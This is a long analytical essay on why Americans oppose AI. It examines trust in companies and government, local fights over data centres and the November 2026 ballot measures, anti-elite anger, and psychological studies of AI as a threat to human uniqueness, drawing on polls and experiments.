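| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived danger | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

People who distrust AI companies are more likely to want AI slowed down, but the link with perceived danger is about three and a half times as strong. Distrust and fear also overlap a lot, since accounting for perceived danger halves the link with distrust, from 0.27 to 0.14. The full effect of distrust is closer to 0.27 if distrust makes people see more danger, but 0.14 or less if fear of AI makes them distrust the companies. It isn't possible to tell which from a survey taken at one time.

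People who trust government more are keener on restrictions, which looks odd, but someone who thinks officials are useless has little reason to ask them for rules. The measure also mixes trust with the belief that governments have the power to regulate AI. But when the survey asked simply about trust in governments, people with less trust were more likely to want AI slowed (a correlation of −0.28). This fits the power claim, although the correlation doesn't account for people's other attitudes.

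A much larger survey found that trust in tech firms and trust in government made no significant difference to whether people wanted AI regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. Those who thought AI very risky were more likely to want regulation.

They also ran an experiment on who should be in charge, in which respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal promoted innovation or safety, put governments or tech firms in charge, and set national or international rules. Proposals for safety won about 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. Proposals that put governments in charge beat those that put firms in charge by only about a quarter of that margin, and for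 AI in the workplace respondents had no clear preference between the two.

In the experiment, well-educated, high-earning managers and professionals preferred government control more strongly than everyone else did. This suggests that anger at corporate power isn't the main source of hostility to AI, since that anger should have made ordinary people especially keen to take control away from companies. But no proposal gave workers or citizens a say. A warehouse worker who wants one may not care much whether a company or the government makes decisions without her.

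In a May 2024 survey, Palm and colleagues asked 1,330 Americans a question closer to the power claim, whether Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate while planning for any side effects of AI. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and each step up went with 0.38 points more support for developing AI, also on a seven-point scale. Someone who strongly agreed would therefore be about 2.3 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person who strongly disagreed. Optimism about what science does for society made a difference of about 1.3 points, and party made no difference. But the question partly measures opinion of AI itself, so 2.3 points probably overstates how much the willingness to let companies decide matters.

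The three studies agree reasonably well, though all used opt-in or similar panels and most of their outcomes were about rules for AI rather than dislike of it. In some surveys, people who distrust those in charge are more likely to oppose AI, but this link is weaker than the one between opposition and fear of what AI will do.

### The fight over data centres

People can do very little about most decisions on AI. OpenAI doesn't need permission from anyone in Ohio to release a model, and a company can replace its call centre with AI without a public hearing. But a developer who wants to build a data centre usually needs a permit and a grid connection, and sometimes a change in zoning, which gives local people a chance to stop it.

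Opposition to data centres has grown very quickly. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) describes national polling on them as broadly neutral. In August 2026, *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) reported a survey by the climate news site Heatmap in which 75 percent of Americans opposed a data centre near them and about 15 percent supported one. In a July Fox News poll, 70 percent were against and 30 percent in favour. Opposition goes beyond people's own neighbourhoods. ABC News reports that in the October Ipsos poll, about two thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities.

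*The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that local opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Wooldridge puts the figure for all of 2025 at $156 billion. Part of the increase may come from developers proposing more and larger projects, and a delayed project can still go ahead.

New York went furthest. On 14 July 2026 its Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new hyperscale data centres, which are very large and house thousands of servers. It was the country's first statewide moratorium, according to News 12's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). The property trade publication Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted development at $10 billion. ABC7 New York's *Gov. Hochul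 signs executive order pausing new AI data centers* (2026) reports that the pause is meant to give state lawmakers time to consider protections for residents and the environment.

Hochul's reasons were practical. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, and she also mentioned water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The state legislature had already passed a bill with a one-year moratorium, but she decided to act on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). So opponents of data centres won even their most important victory through one official's signature, although elected lawmakers had voted for much the same thing.

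### Data centres on the ballot

In November 2026, voters in many places could decide directly whether to limit data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 local measures, and voters backed a restriction or a ban in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, enough to power roughly 20,000 homes. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans.

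Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that several of the Ohio measures won around 70 percent of the vote or more. She also reports that all ten Ohio cities and villages where the campaign group Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments passed them. Some of these places were rejecting a particular project, while others had no project to reject but had seen what happened to their neighbours.

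These votes are better evidence than most polls because people voted only on data centres, and the results often had real consequences. The votes took place where opponents had organised, so the towns may not be typical. But in a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so the towns can't have been very unusual.

Elections for office are much harder to interpret. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Georgia Democrats also won a third seat on the five-member commission that regulates utilities, taking control of it for the first time since 1996. Ruddock herself warns that a single issue rarely decides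 a big race, and voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration raids.

In the Michigan Senate race, Mike Rogers, the Republican, supported a one-year moratorium on building data centres. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who beat him, supported a local moratorium and federal regulation. A voter who cared only about stopping data centres had little reason to prefer either candidate. In Pennsylvania, both candidates for governor ran advertisements accusing the other of being too friendly to data centres.

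Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is part of a network that spent millions on the elections, in races from South Carolina to Arizona. Ruddock says the spending achieved little. That might somewhat reassure people who believe that tech companies control politics, although companies can influence officials in other ways after an election.

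### Leverage or electricity bills?

Reporters explained the ballot results differently. Barrett (2026), in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, wrote that voters had made their power bills a ballot issue. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, saw anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. For Fox Business, Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, listed concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of building. In The Intercept, a left-wing news site, Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, wrote that voters had fought back against "tech oligarchs". Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so each account could be right about some voters.

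Sun, writing on jasmi.news, thinks people fight data centres because they have no other leverage over AI. Her friends in the industry complain that a local ban only sends the data centre to another country. She thinks they are probably right but overlook why people are fighting.

The simpler explanation is that people don't want higher bills, a strain on the water supply or a constant hum, and would oppose an aluminium smelter with the same drawbacks. Their opinion of AI should have little effect on their opposition if this explanation is right, and a large effect if Sun is right.

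Most of the polling supports the simpler explanation:

- When Fox News asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, energy and water came first, and dislike of AI came far below them.
- In TrueDot's October survey, more people named electricity bills as their worry about data centres than named harms from AI.
- In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose sharply while opinion of AI hardly changed.
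- Some people who like AI oppose data centres. In the Ipsos poll, 42 percent of adults called AI good for society, which leaves 58 percent who didn't. Since about two thirds opposed new data centres, at least 8 percent must have liked AI and opposed them anyway.

Voters in four Ohio towns banned only data centres above 25 megawatts, which also fits the simpler explanation, because smaller data centres can run AI too.

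Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that people object only to the costs. Noise and water use can't explain why two thirds of Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the country, though worries about the grid might. In Indiana, councilman Ron Gibson told a planning meeting that a data centre would create 300 jobs in three years, and people kept booing. If only the costs mattered, the promise of jobs should have eased the anger at least a little, unless people didn't believe it.

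The most detailed evidence comes from Reddit. Koyama and colleagues collected 798 posts about data centres and 102,328 comments, and used a language model to label each post as for, against or neutral. Posts against data centres outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to 1. The researchers then sorted the arguments against them into groups:

| Subject of the argument | Share |
|---|---|
| Use of water, electricity and other resources | 42.8% |
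| Siting decisions and secrecy | 34.2% |
| Political opposition to data centres | 13% |
| Accountability of politicians and companies | 8% |

Complaints about secrecy and accountability together came to 42.2 percent, so complaints about how decisions were made were as common as complaints about resources. Posts with emotional or provocative political framing also drew the most engagement, while comments on water and power were scattered through less active discussions. Reddit's users aren't typical Americans, and people who post about a planning fight are probably more interested in how it was run than their neighbours are, so secrecy complaints are likely to be less common among opponents as a whole.

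A resident who learns too late that the county has been negotiating with a developer for a year is angry at having no say over a building, and she may have no wish to influence AI. Her complaint about secrecy is not quite what Sun has in mind, but it is still a grievance about power, and it matches the procedural fairness experiments better than Sun's version does. In the research that Koyama and colleagues review, public hearings often come late in the process, and residents describe surprise at how fast their area has changed. Residents consulted that late are like the students who gave their opinion after the experimenter had decided.

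This suggests that worries about bills and water start most local fights, and that secrecy makes them worse. Sun is probably right about a smaller group, such as activists who care about AI itself and go to planning meetings because there are no public meetings about new models. Her idea also helps to explain why opposition to AI turned into action at data centres first. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but local boards vote on data centres, not on whether companies may automate work.

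### Attacks on people

A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026, a man attacked Sam Altman's home with a Molotov cocktail, and within four days two other people shot at his door. Nobody was hurt. Sun reports that the first attacker was 20, had joined an online chat group for people who want to pause AI, and had written that AI executives were gambling with people's lives. She says she doesn't know what motivated any of the attackers. But the 20-year-old's writing was about human extinction, so he may have been driven more by fear of the technology than by anger about unequal wealth or power.

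The shooting at Gibson's home in Indiana the same month was more plainly about a local decision, because he had recently approved a data centre. Sun calls these attacks warning shots and expects worse to come. That may happen, but three incidents are very weak evidence about ordinary opponents in a country where tens of millions of adults think badly of AI. In November, the people who wanted to stop data centres did so by voting.

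### New target, old anger?

Americans were angry at elites long before ChatGPT, and most already thought the economy was rigged. AI companies may be only the latest target of that anger. The blog essay *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes the technology writer Brian Merchant, who takes this view. He thinks that what Sun calls AI populism, the view of AI as an elite political project, is just populism, and that people see AI as speeding up an unfairness they already knew about.

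The essay blames the anger on about half a century of elites enriching themselves in the United States and other English-speaking countries, while unions weakened, housing became more expensive and workers took on more risk. It argues that, as a result, people don't believe the same elites will share the benefits of AI. It also quotes the columnist Michelle Goldberg, who thinks tech billionaires talk so openly about putting people out of work because they have little fear of what voters think. On this view, people's lack of say over AI is part of a wider lack of say over anything important.

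There is some support for this. Voters in Cygnal's post-election survey wanted a crackdown on AI companies and data centres, but also on health insurers and drug companies, which have little in common with AI except that they are large and unpopular. In Texas, the campaigner Matthew Rodriguez told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same people closing their schools and giving billions to data centres. His complaint has a basis, since the state's sales tax exemption for data centres may cost about $3.3 billion, but it is more about public money than about AI.

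General anger can't easily explain the timing, though. It was already there in 2024, when national opinion on data centres was still fairly neutral. Doubt about AI companies was 59 percent in both 2024 and 2026, while opposition to data centres rose sharply. General anger could still make people quicker to turn against a new technology when they notice higher bills or fear for their jobs.

Who is building the data centre also matters. Residents of Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, have been fighting one planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, not by a tech billionaire. They might see a big university as part of the elite, but if any powerful institution counts as elite, anger at elites becomes hard to distinguish from anger at having no say.

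International data also suggest that broad political attitudes explain only part of what people think of AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, taken from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of people's beliefs. They sorted respondents into eleven groups with similar values and social positions, without using their views on AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49.1 percent in the least favourable group to 62.2 percent in the most favourable. Most of the disagreement was within groups, and the best single predictor was optimism about science and technology in general. Trust also mattered, but its effect depended on the institution. The groups should have been much further apart if a general grudge against those in charge decided what people think of AI. However, an average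 over so many countries could hide a stronger link between that grudge and views of AI in the United States.

An experiment could separate these explanations better than any of this evidence. Researchers could describe a data centre of the same size and in the same location to everyone, and change one other fact at a time. In the starting version, a large tech company would build it after private talks with the council, and residents' bills would go up. The table gives the effect each explanation predicts.

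| Change to the starting version | If people object to bills | If people object to having no say | If people are angry at elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays all the extra costs | Opposition falls | No change | Little change |
| Residents hold a binding vote, and it passes | No change | Opposition falls | Little change |
| The town's own utility builds it instead | No change | No change | Opposition falls |

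Asking the same people about AI in general would show whether their feelings about the data centre carry over to the technology. The November votes are a real example of the second change, but opponents of data centres lost only one of the 41 measures, so the results mostly show how people feel after getting their way. They offer little evidence on the harder test of procedural fairness, which is whether people accept a decision that went against them.

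## Do people reject AI because it threatens human uniqueness?

Suppose a government sent everyone a share of AI's profits, covered the increase in their electricity bills and let every town vote on its data centres. If people dislike AI only because of unequal gains and unequal power, most of the hostility should fade. If the centrality claim is right, many people would still resent living alongside machines that write, paint and reason as well as they do.

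Psychologists have tested parts of this claim in experiments. Reading about AI changes which traits people consider essential to being human, and people are wary of machines in jobs that seem to need feeling or intuition. But most of these experiments test whether people want to use a machine for a particular task. Believing in human uniqueness is only weakly correlated with disliking AI, and it doesn't predict well which groups dislike AI most.

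### Two complaints about AI that isn't human-centred

People who say that AI isn't human-centred can mean two things. Some object to the builders' aim of making systems that outperform people instead of helping them. Others feel that a machine with human abilities lowers the standing of human beings, whatever its builders intended.

*How AI Fails Us*, a Harvard discussion paper by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), argues that the goal in OpenAI's mission statement, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", concentrates power. They reason that a company that wants a machine to match people without their help will spend as much as possible on the machine and employ as few people as possible to build it. Their example is Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI to develop GPT-3, an early language model, with a staff of about 150. They would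 prefer to fund technology that helps people work together, as Wikipedia does.

This is an argument about jobs and about who decides, so it belongs with the claims about gains and power.

The phrase "human-centred" doesn't help separate the two complaints. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Guest (2025) shows that universities, companies and regulators use the phrase for several aims, including supporting people's skills and matching human performance. She thinks the relationship between a machine and its user matters most. A calculator helps an adult who can already add, but a child who relies on one may never learn to. On this view, a chatbot can help one student and hold back another, so people who use the same product can reasonably disagree about whether it is human-centred.

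### From Copernicus to chatbots

The complaint about human status is older than AI. In a 1917 essay, Sigmund Freud listed three blows that science had dealt to human self-regard. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals. Freud attributed the third blow to his own psychoanalysis, which taught that people are not fully in control of their own minds.

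Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, added a fourth blow in his book *The Fourth Revolution* (2014). He credited it to Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the computer in the 1930s. After the first three blows, people could still believe that only they could reason and handle information, but computers ended that belief too. Floridi doesn't think these machines are intelligent, but he thinks they only need to do well at tasks that used to require intelligence.

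Bratton goes further. He thinks AI shows that intelligence is not unique to humans, and he sorts Western reactions to it into psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. People in denial say that AI is just statistics, and people who are bargaining hope to tame it with laws and ethics boards. Among the angry, conservatives defend the human soul and progressives a more political kind of human spark, but he thinks both groups are protecting the idea that humans are exceptional.

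This scheme can classify any reaction, so no reaction can count as evidence against it. A woman who wants a law against AI hiring tools might be bargaining over a lost view of the world, but she might also have been turned down for a job by one of those tools.

Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call AI a fourth decentring. They think it is more intimate than the earlier ones. Few people in 1543 read Copernicus, but anyone with a phone now meets machine intelligence every day in predictive text and automatic translation. They expect people to react to AI as they did to Darwin, first with denial and ridicule and then with gradual acceptance.

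Their historical cases are the trial of Galileo in 1633 and the Oxford debate over evolution in 1860 between the biologist Thomas Huxley and Bishop Samuel Wilberforce. These were quarrels among scholars and churchmen, so they are weak evidence of what farmers or weavers felt. The historian Dennis Danielson also disputes the idea that Copernicus demoted the Earth by moving it from the centre of the universe. He argues that medieval thinkers regarded the centre as the lowest point, where heavy and corruptible matter collected.

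### Realistic and symbolic threats

Psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan developed a more testable version of the idea to explain prejudice between groups. It distinguishes realistic threats to people's safety, jobs or money from symbolic threats to their values, beliefs or identity. A man who fears that immigrants will lower his wages feels a realistic threat, and if he fears that they will change his country's customs, he feels a symbolic one.

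The same distinction applies to AI. An illustrator who loses $20,000 a year to an image generator faces a realistic threat, while an amateur who has never sold a picture but minds that a machine can now draw faces only a symbolic one.

The gains claim is mostly about realistic threats, and the centrality claim is about a symbolic one. However, AI can threaten identity at several levels, since someone may feel that it lowers the standing of humanity, her profession or herself. Freud, Floridi and Bratton wrote about humanity, but many experiments measure how people feel about themselves or their work.

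### Redefining what is human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin at Stanford ran the best-known experiments about humanity as a whole. According to Simmons (2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*), they became interested when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's top players at the board game Go. People discussing the news seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do.

Santoro and Monin listed 20 human traits. They expected people to think that AI shared ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. They put humans ahead of AI on every trait, only slightly for the shared ten but by a wide margin for the distinctive ten.

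They then gave half of about 800 people an article about the AI revolution and the other half an article about the remarkable abilities of trees. Afterwards everyone rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential, which Santoro and Monin call the "AI effect". In a later experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same result.

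In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they report that their four experiments included a total of nearly 5,000 people, who read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. They ask whether people who now use these tools every day still feel threatened, which their data can't show.

The AI effect shows that people care about what sets humans apart, but it isn't clear that they felt threatened. Santoro and Monin had predicted that people would also defensively play down the traits that AI shares, but participants thought logic was just as essential to being human as before.

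The effect might even protect people from feeling dethroned. If they decide that love and humour are what make us human, a machine that is better at logic takes nothing important from them. This would stop working if people came to think that AI had humour and feelings too, but most were far from that view in the latest study of the question, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025). Its 975 participants rated 26 entities, some of them AI systems. They placed AI between inanimate objects and ants in its ability to plan and act, and they rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock.

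Machines that seem more human may have the opposite effect from the one Santoro and Monin found. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, people credited machines that had social and emotional skills with something like a human mind, then judged real people to be less human and treated them worse. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities that no human has, perhaps because people then saw humans and machines as very different. So AI can make people value humans more or less, depending on how similar the two appear, but neither reaction amounts to hostility to AI.

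### Replaced by a robot or by a person

If people resent AI as a rival to humanity, losing a job to a machine should hurt more than losing it to another person. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that whether it does depends on whose job is lost.

Researchers asked people to imagine a company that was replacing its employees with either new staff or robots. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67 percent of participants preferred human replacements when they imagined watching from outside, but only 40 percent did when they imagined that the job was their own. Questions about sadness, anger and frustration showed the same reversal. *Study assesses psychological impact of job losses through technology*, a summary by the Technical University of Munich, reports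 that the team ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. The results were similar among people who had recently lost their jobs.

This is because people measure themselves against other people. A worker replaced by a colleague may conclude that he is better than she is, but few people feel ashamed of being replaced by a robot. Participants felt that being replaced by a machine rather than a person threatened their self-worth less and their economic future more. In the Stephans' terms, the symbolic threat was smaller and the realistic threat larger, the reverse of what one would expect from the centrality claim.

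The 67 percent who preferred that other people be replaced by humans rather than robots may have been showing loyalty to humans. But they may also have been thinking about jobs, since replacing a worker with a robot, unlike hiring another person, eliminates a job.

The result may be out of date. In 2019 most people had never encountered a machine that could write their reports, and a worker might compare herself more readily with a chatbot that can. But according to the summary, the blow to self-worth was also smaller when people imagined losing their job to a worker who relied on AI. Fuchs suggests that workers' representatives, for instance, may resist job losses to automation less than job losses to outsourcing. If he is right, human pride would weaken the backlash.

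### Dating advice, money and medicine

If the centrality claim is right, people should mind AI more when it paints or consoles than when it schedules lorries. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann tested a similar prediction in 2019, in four online lab studies with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000.

Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a field study of four Facebook adverts, each offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the dating advert when the advice came from a human. For financial advice, the source made no difference.

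That fits the prediction, but the researchers' explanation has little to do with status. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann write in *Let the Machine Decide* that people think machines share human logic but not human emotion, and so expect them to be worse at tasks that call for intuition. People avoided the algorithm because they thought it would give bad advice. When the researchers described dating advice as a task that benefits from numbers, people trusted the algorithm more. When they made algorithms seem more human in their handling of emotion, people used them more for subjective tasks. If people were defending a human monopoly on feeling, a more emotional machine should have put them off.

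Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use health care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. They attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that AI will overlook what is particular about a patient. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted AI more.

In Longoni and colleagues' research on resistance to medical AI, "uniqueness" refers to the individual patient, not the human species. Someone who doesn't think humans are special as a species can still worry that a program will ignore her rare allergy. The resistance disappeared when the AI offered personalised care, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision. An objection to machines taking over a human role should not depend on whether the patient is oneself.

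The resistance also depends on how well the AI performs. Critics who reanalysed the data found that people preferred the human only when both had an equally good record, and clearly preferred the AI when it had a better one. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) reply in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they never claimed otherwise, and that people weigh their resistance against factors such as cost and performance.

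These experiments are seven years old, and behaviour has changed a lot since then. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Gallup didn't ask whether they would have preferred a human, but any reluctance to take personal advice from a machine hasn't stopped most young people from doing it.

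### Both threats in one sample

The newer studies address related questions instead of repeating the 2019 designs, and three of them measure each participant on several possible reasons for disliking AI.

The study that tests the centrality claim most directly is *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues, 2025). In February and March 2025, the researchers surveyed 296 students at Polish universities, most of them in the social sciences. Their new four-question scale, AGAWA, measures attitudes to generative AI as a colleague, including whether it would help in one's own work and whether using it raises moral objections. They compared these attitudes with scores on three other scales. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in attitudes associated with each factor.

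| Factor | Correlation with a positive attitude to AI at work | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about interacting with AI | −0.56 | 32% |
| Fear of AI with human-like traits | −0.44 | 19% |
| Belief in human uniqueness | −0.23 | 5% |

Students who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were a little less positive about AI, but anxiety about dealing with it mattered far more. The factors also overlap, because students who believed in human uniqueness tended to be more anxious (a correlation of 0.50). We can use the published correlations to estimate how much of the link with uniqueness remains among students who are equally anxious about interacting with AI. The standard formula for this partial correlation gives

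$$\frac{-0.225-(-0.562\times 0.495)}{\sqrt{(1-0.562^2)(1-0.495^2)}}\approx 0.07,$$

which is close enough to zero to be chance in a sample of this size. So among equally anxious students, those who believed in human uniqueness were no more negative about AI than the rest.

The belief may still affect attitudes by making some students anxious in the first place, in which case the original figure of −0.23 is the better estimate of its effect. Even then, the belief would explain only about a twentieth of the differences in attitude. Fear of human-like AI might also count as a symbolic threat, but its link with attitude falls from −0.44 to about −0.10 in the same calculation. The study can't show what causes what, and the students may differ from older workers with careers to lose.

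Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, showed 138 people a short video, randomly varying whether viewers believed an AI or a human had made it and whether it contained errors. People who thought an AI had made the video felt more negative emotions, and the errors made no difference. The researchers then tested whether realistic threat, symbolic threat (to identity) or "intergroup anxiety", which is apprehension about dealing with an outside group, linked those emotions to a lower intention to use AI tools. Only the anxiety did so reliably.

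The sample is too small to rule out the other two. With 69 people on each side, a comparison would miss a true difference of a third of a standard deviation about half the time. But this is the second study in which unease about dealing with AI predicted attitudes better than beliefs about what AI means for humanity did. That unease overlaps with concern about status, because it includes people's fear that AI will judge or outperform them personally.

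Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran the largest of the three studies, with 2,702 people in four experiments. They described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. If people reject AI because it threatens human uniqueness, a sentient AI should alarm them most, since Santoro and Monin's participants counted feelings among the traits distinctive to humans.

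Describing an AI as autonomous generally raised people's sense of threat more than describing it as sentient, which had inconsistent effects. Describing it as sentient did make people more inclined to think that AI deserves moral consideration, so they seem to have responded partly with sympathy. The measure of threat combined realistic and symbolic threats, though, so we can't tell how much of the worry about autonomy was about safety and how much was about status.

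### Choosing a service and opposing a technology

A person who won't take dating advice from an algorithm may have nothing against algorithms, and her choice leaves other people free to use them. Someone who is part of the AI backlash also wants to stop or restrict what other people do with AI. Most of the experiments are about the first kind of person.

| Study | What people chose or rated | What it concerns |
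|---|---|---|
| Castelo and colleagues | Which adverts to click and which adviser to trust | Choosing a service |
| Longoni and colleagues | Whether to use AI health care and how much to pay | Choosing a service |
| Gabbiadini and colleagues | Whether they intend to use AI tools | Choosing a service |
| Sikorski and colleagues | Whether they accept AI as a colleague | Mostly choosing a service |
| Granulo and colleagues | How they feel when a machine takes a job | Feelings about automation |
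| Pauketat and colleagues | How threatening AI is and what rules they want | Opposing a technology |

Only the last study asked directly about policy, and its results weaken the centrality claim. Describing an AI as autonomous made people feel more threatened but did not change the rules they wanted, and describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects on their policy preferences. However, Pauketat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who read that a robot was autonomous saw a greater threat to human uniqueness and identity, as well as to safety and resources, and were more willing to halt robotics research. This study comes closest to showing experimentally that a threat to human status increases opposition to a technology, but because people also saw a greater threat to safety and resources, either threat could have caused the opposition.

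Americans' use of AI has also grown while their opinion of it has stayed poor, so what needs explaining is their dislike of AI rather than a reluctance to use it. If people mainly objected to machines doing human things, we would expect fewer of them to be using AI to write letters and talk through their troubles.

Polls about different uses of AI suggest the same thing. In Annenberg's surveys, more people expected AI to harm the creative arts than to help them, which fits the centrality claim. But the gap was three times as wide for privacy, and worries about privacy don't come from a belief in human uniqueness. People may also expect harm to the arts because they think artists will lose income.

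### Are religious people the most hostile?

If AI hurts people by undermining their belief that humans are special, it should hurt most when that belief is central to their lives. Christians, Jews and Muslims traditionally give humans a special place in creation, so religious people and social conservatives should be among the most hostile to AI.

There is some evidence that they do. *God or the Machine?* (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and found that more religious people were more anxious about AI. It also surveyed 411 religious Americans and found that the more religious respondents had more negative attitudes toward AI. It examined several possible reasons, including the belief that God created humans in his own image and an aversion to "playing God". The results suggest that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may both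 play a part. Because these concerns are symbolic, the study is the best support for the claim that ordinary people reject AI because it threatens humans' central place.

The much larger international study by Flanders and Nungsari found no such order. They asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity, a nearly ideal question for this test. The table covers the seven of their eleven groups most clearly defined by religion or secularism, and shows the percentage of people with an opinion who said "good".

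| Group | Outlook | AI is good for humanity % |
|---|---|---|
| Secular private-choice individualists | Secular | 62.2 |
| Agentic associational traditionalists | Religious | 60.7 |
| Faith-centred institutional mainstream | Religious | 60.6 |
| Religious restrictive material solidarists | Religious | 60.3 |
| Secular moderate pluralists | Secular | 55.2 |
| Secular cosmopolitan choice liberals | Secular | 54.1 |
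| Religious social traditionalists | Religious | 49.1 |

The religious social traditionalists are the least favourable to AI, as the centrality claim predicts, but the other three religious groups are more favourable than two of the three secular ones. The simple average is about 58 percent for the religious groups and 57 percent for the secular ones. Religious and traditional countries are, if anything, more favourable than secular countries.

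Both studies can be right, because religion may affect attitudes to AI differently in different countries. Flanders and Nungsari found that, in a group of mostly secular countries that includes the United States, people with a more secular outlook were more favourable to AI once other values were accounted for. So religious Americans may well be somewhat more wary of AI than secular Americans, other things being equal.

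The threat to human uniqueness can't explain much of the American backlash, though. The more concerned party switched from Republicans in 2023 to Democrats by 2026, and Americans' beliefs about the place of humans in creation can't have changed that fast. Concern has risen most sharply among adults under 30, who are generally less religious than older adults.

### Did AI's mathematical discoveries hurt?

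A blow to human status should hurt more when the machine does something more impressive, and AI produced many impressive results in mathematics in the second half of 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder, examines the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics. Thirty-two of them were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859.

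It is too early to tell whether these discoveries bothered the public. Pew last asked its question about concern and excitement in June, before most of them. Ipsos polled in October, but one poll can't show a change. The discoveries did come too late to cause the earlier turns against AI.

I would not expect most people to react strongly to AI that does research mathematics. Santoro and Monin found that people already thought AI shared logic and calculation with humans before ChatGPT existed. Most people can't do research mathematics and don't think of it as what makes them human, so a machine that does it doesn't threaten their sense of being human. Mathematicians are in a different position, because many of them have built their lives around proving theorems.

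A machine that people believed could love or joke as a human does would be a stronger test of the centrality claim than another famous proof. Chatbots already make jokes and act as companions, but if most people still think that ChatGPT feels no more than a rock does, they can regard the jokes as imitation.

### Would the hostility survive fair sharing?

No country has yet shared AI's gains and decisions fairly with everyone, so the evidence on whether resentment would remain is indirect.

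The best evidence comes from an experiment published in July 2026. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to evaluate slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers randomly told some people that an AI had written them and others that a human professional had. Those told that an AI had written the slogans found evaluating them less meaningful.

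Nobody lost a job or any money in this experiment, and the slogans were just as good in both versions. So people lose something when a machine does creative work, and a dividend wouldn't replace it. This fits the centrality claim better than the studies of medicine or dating advice do, because people can't have been reacting to poor quality. But finding a task less meaningful is very different from wanting to stop AI. People may also value the thought of helping a colleague, which doesn't require humans to be superior to machines.

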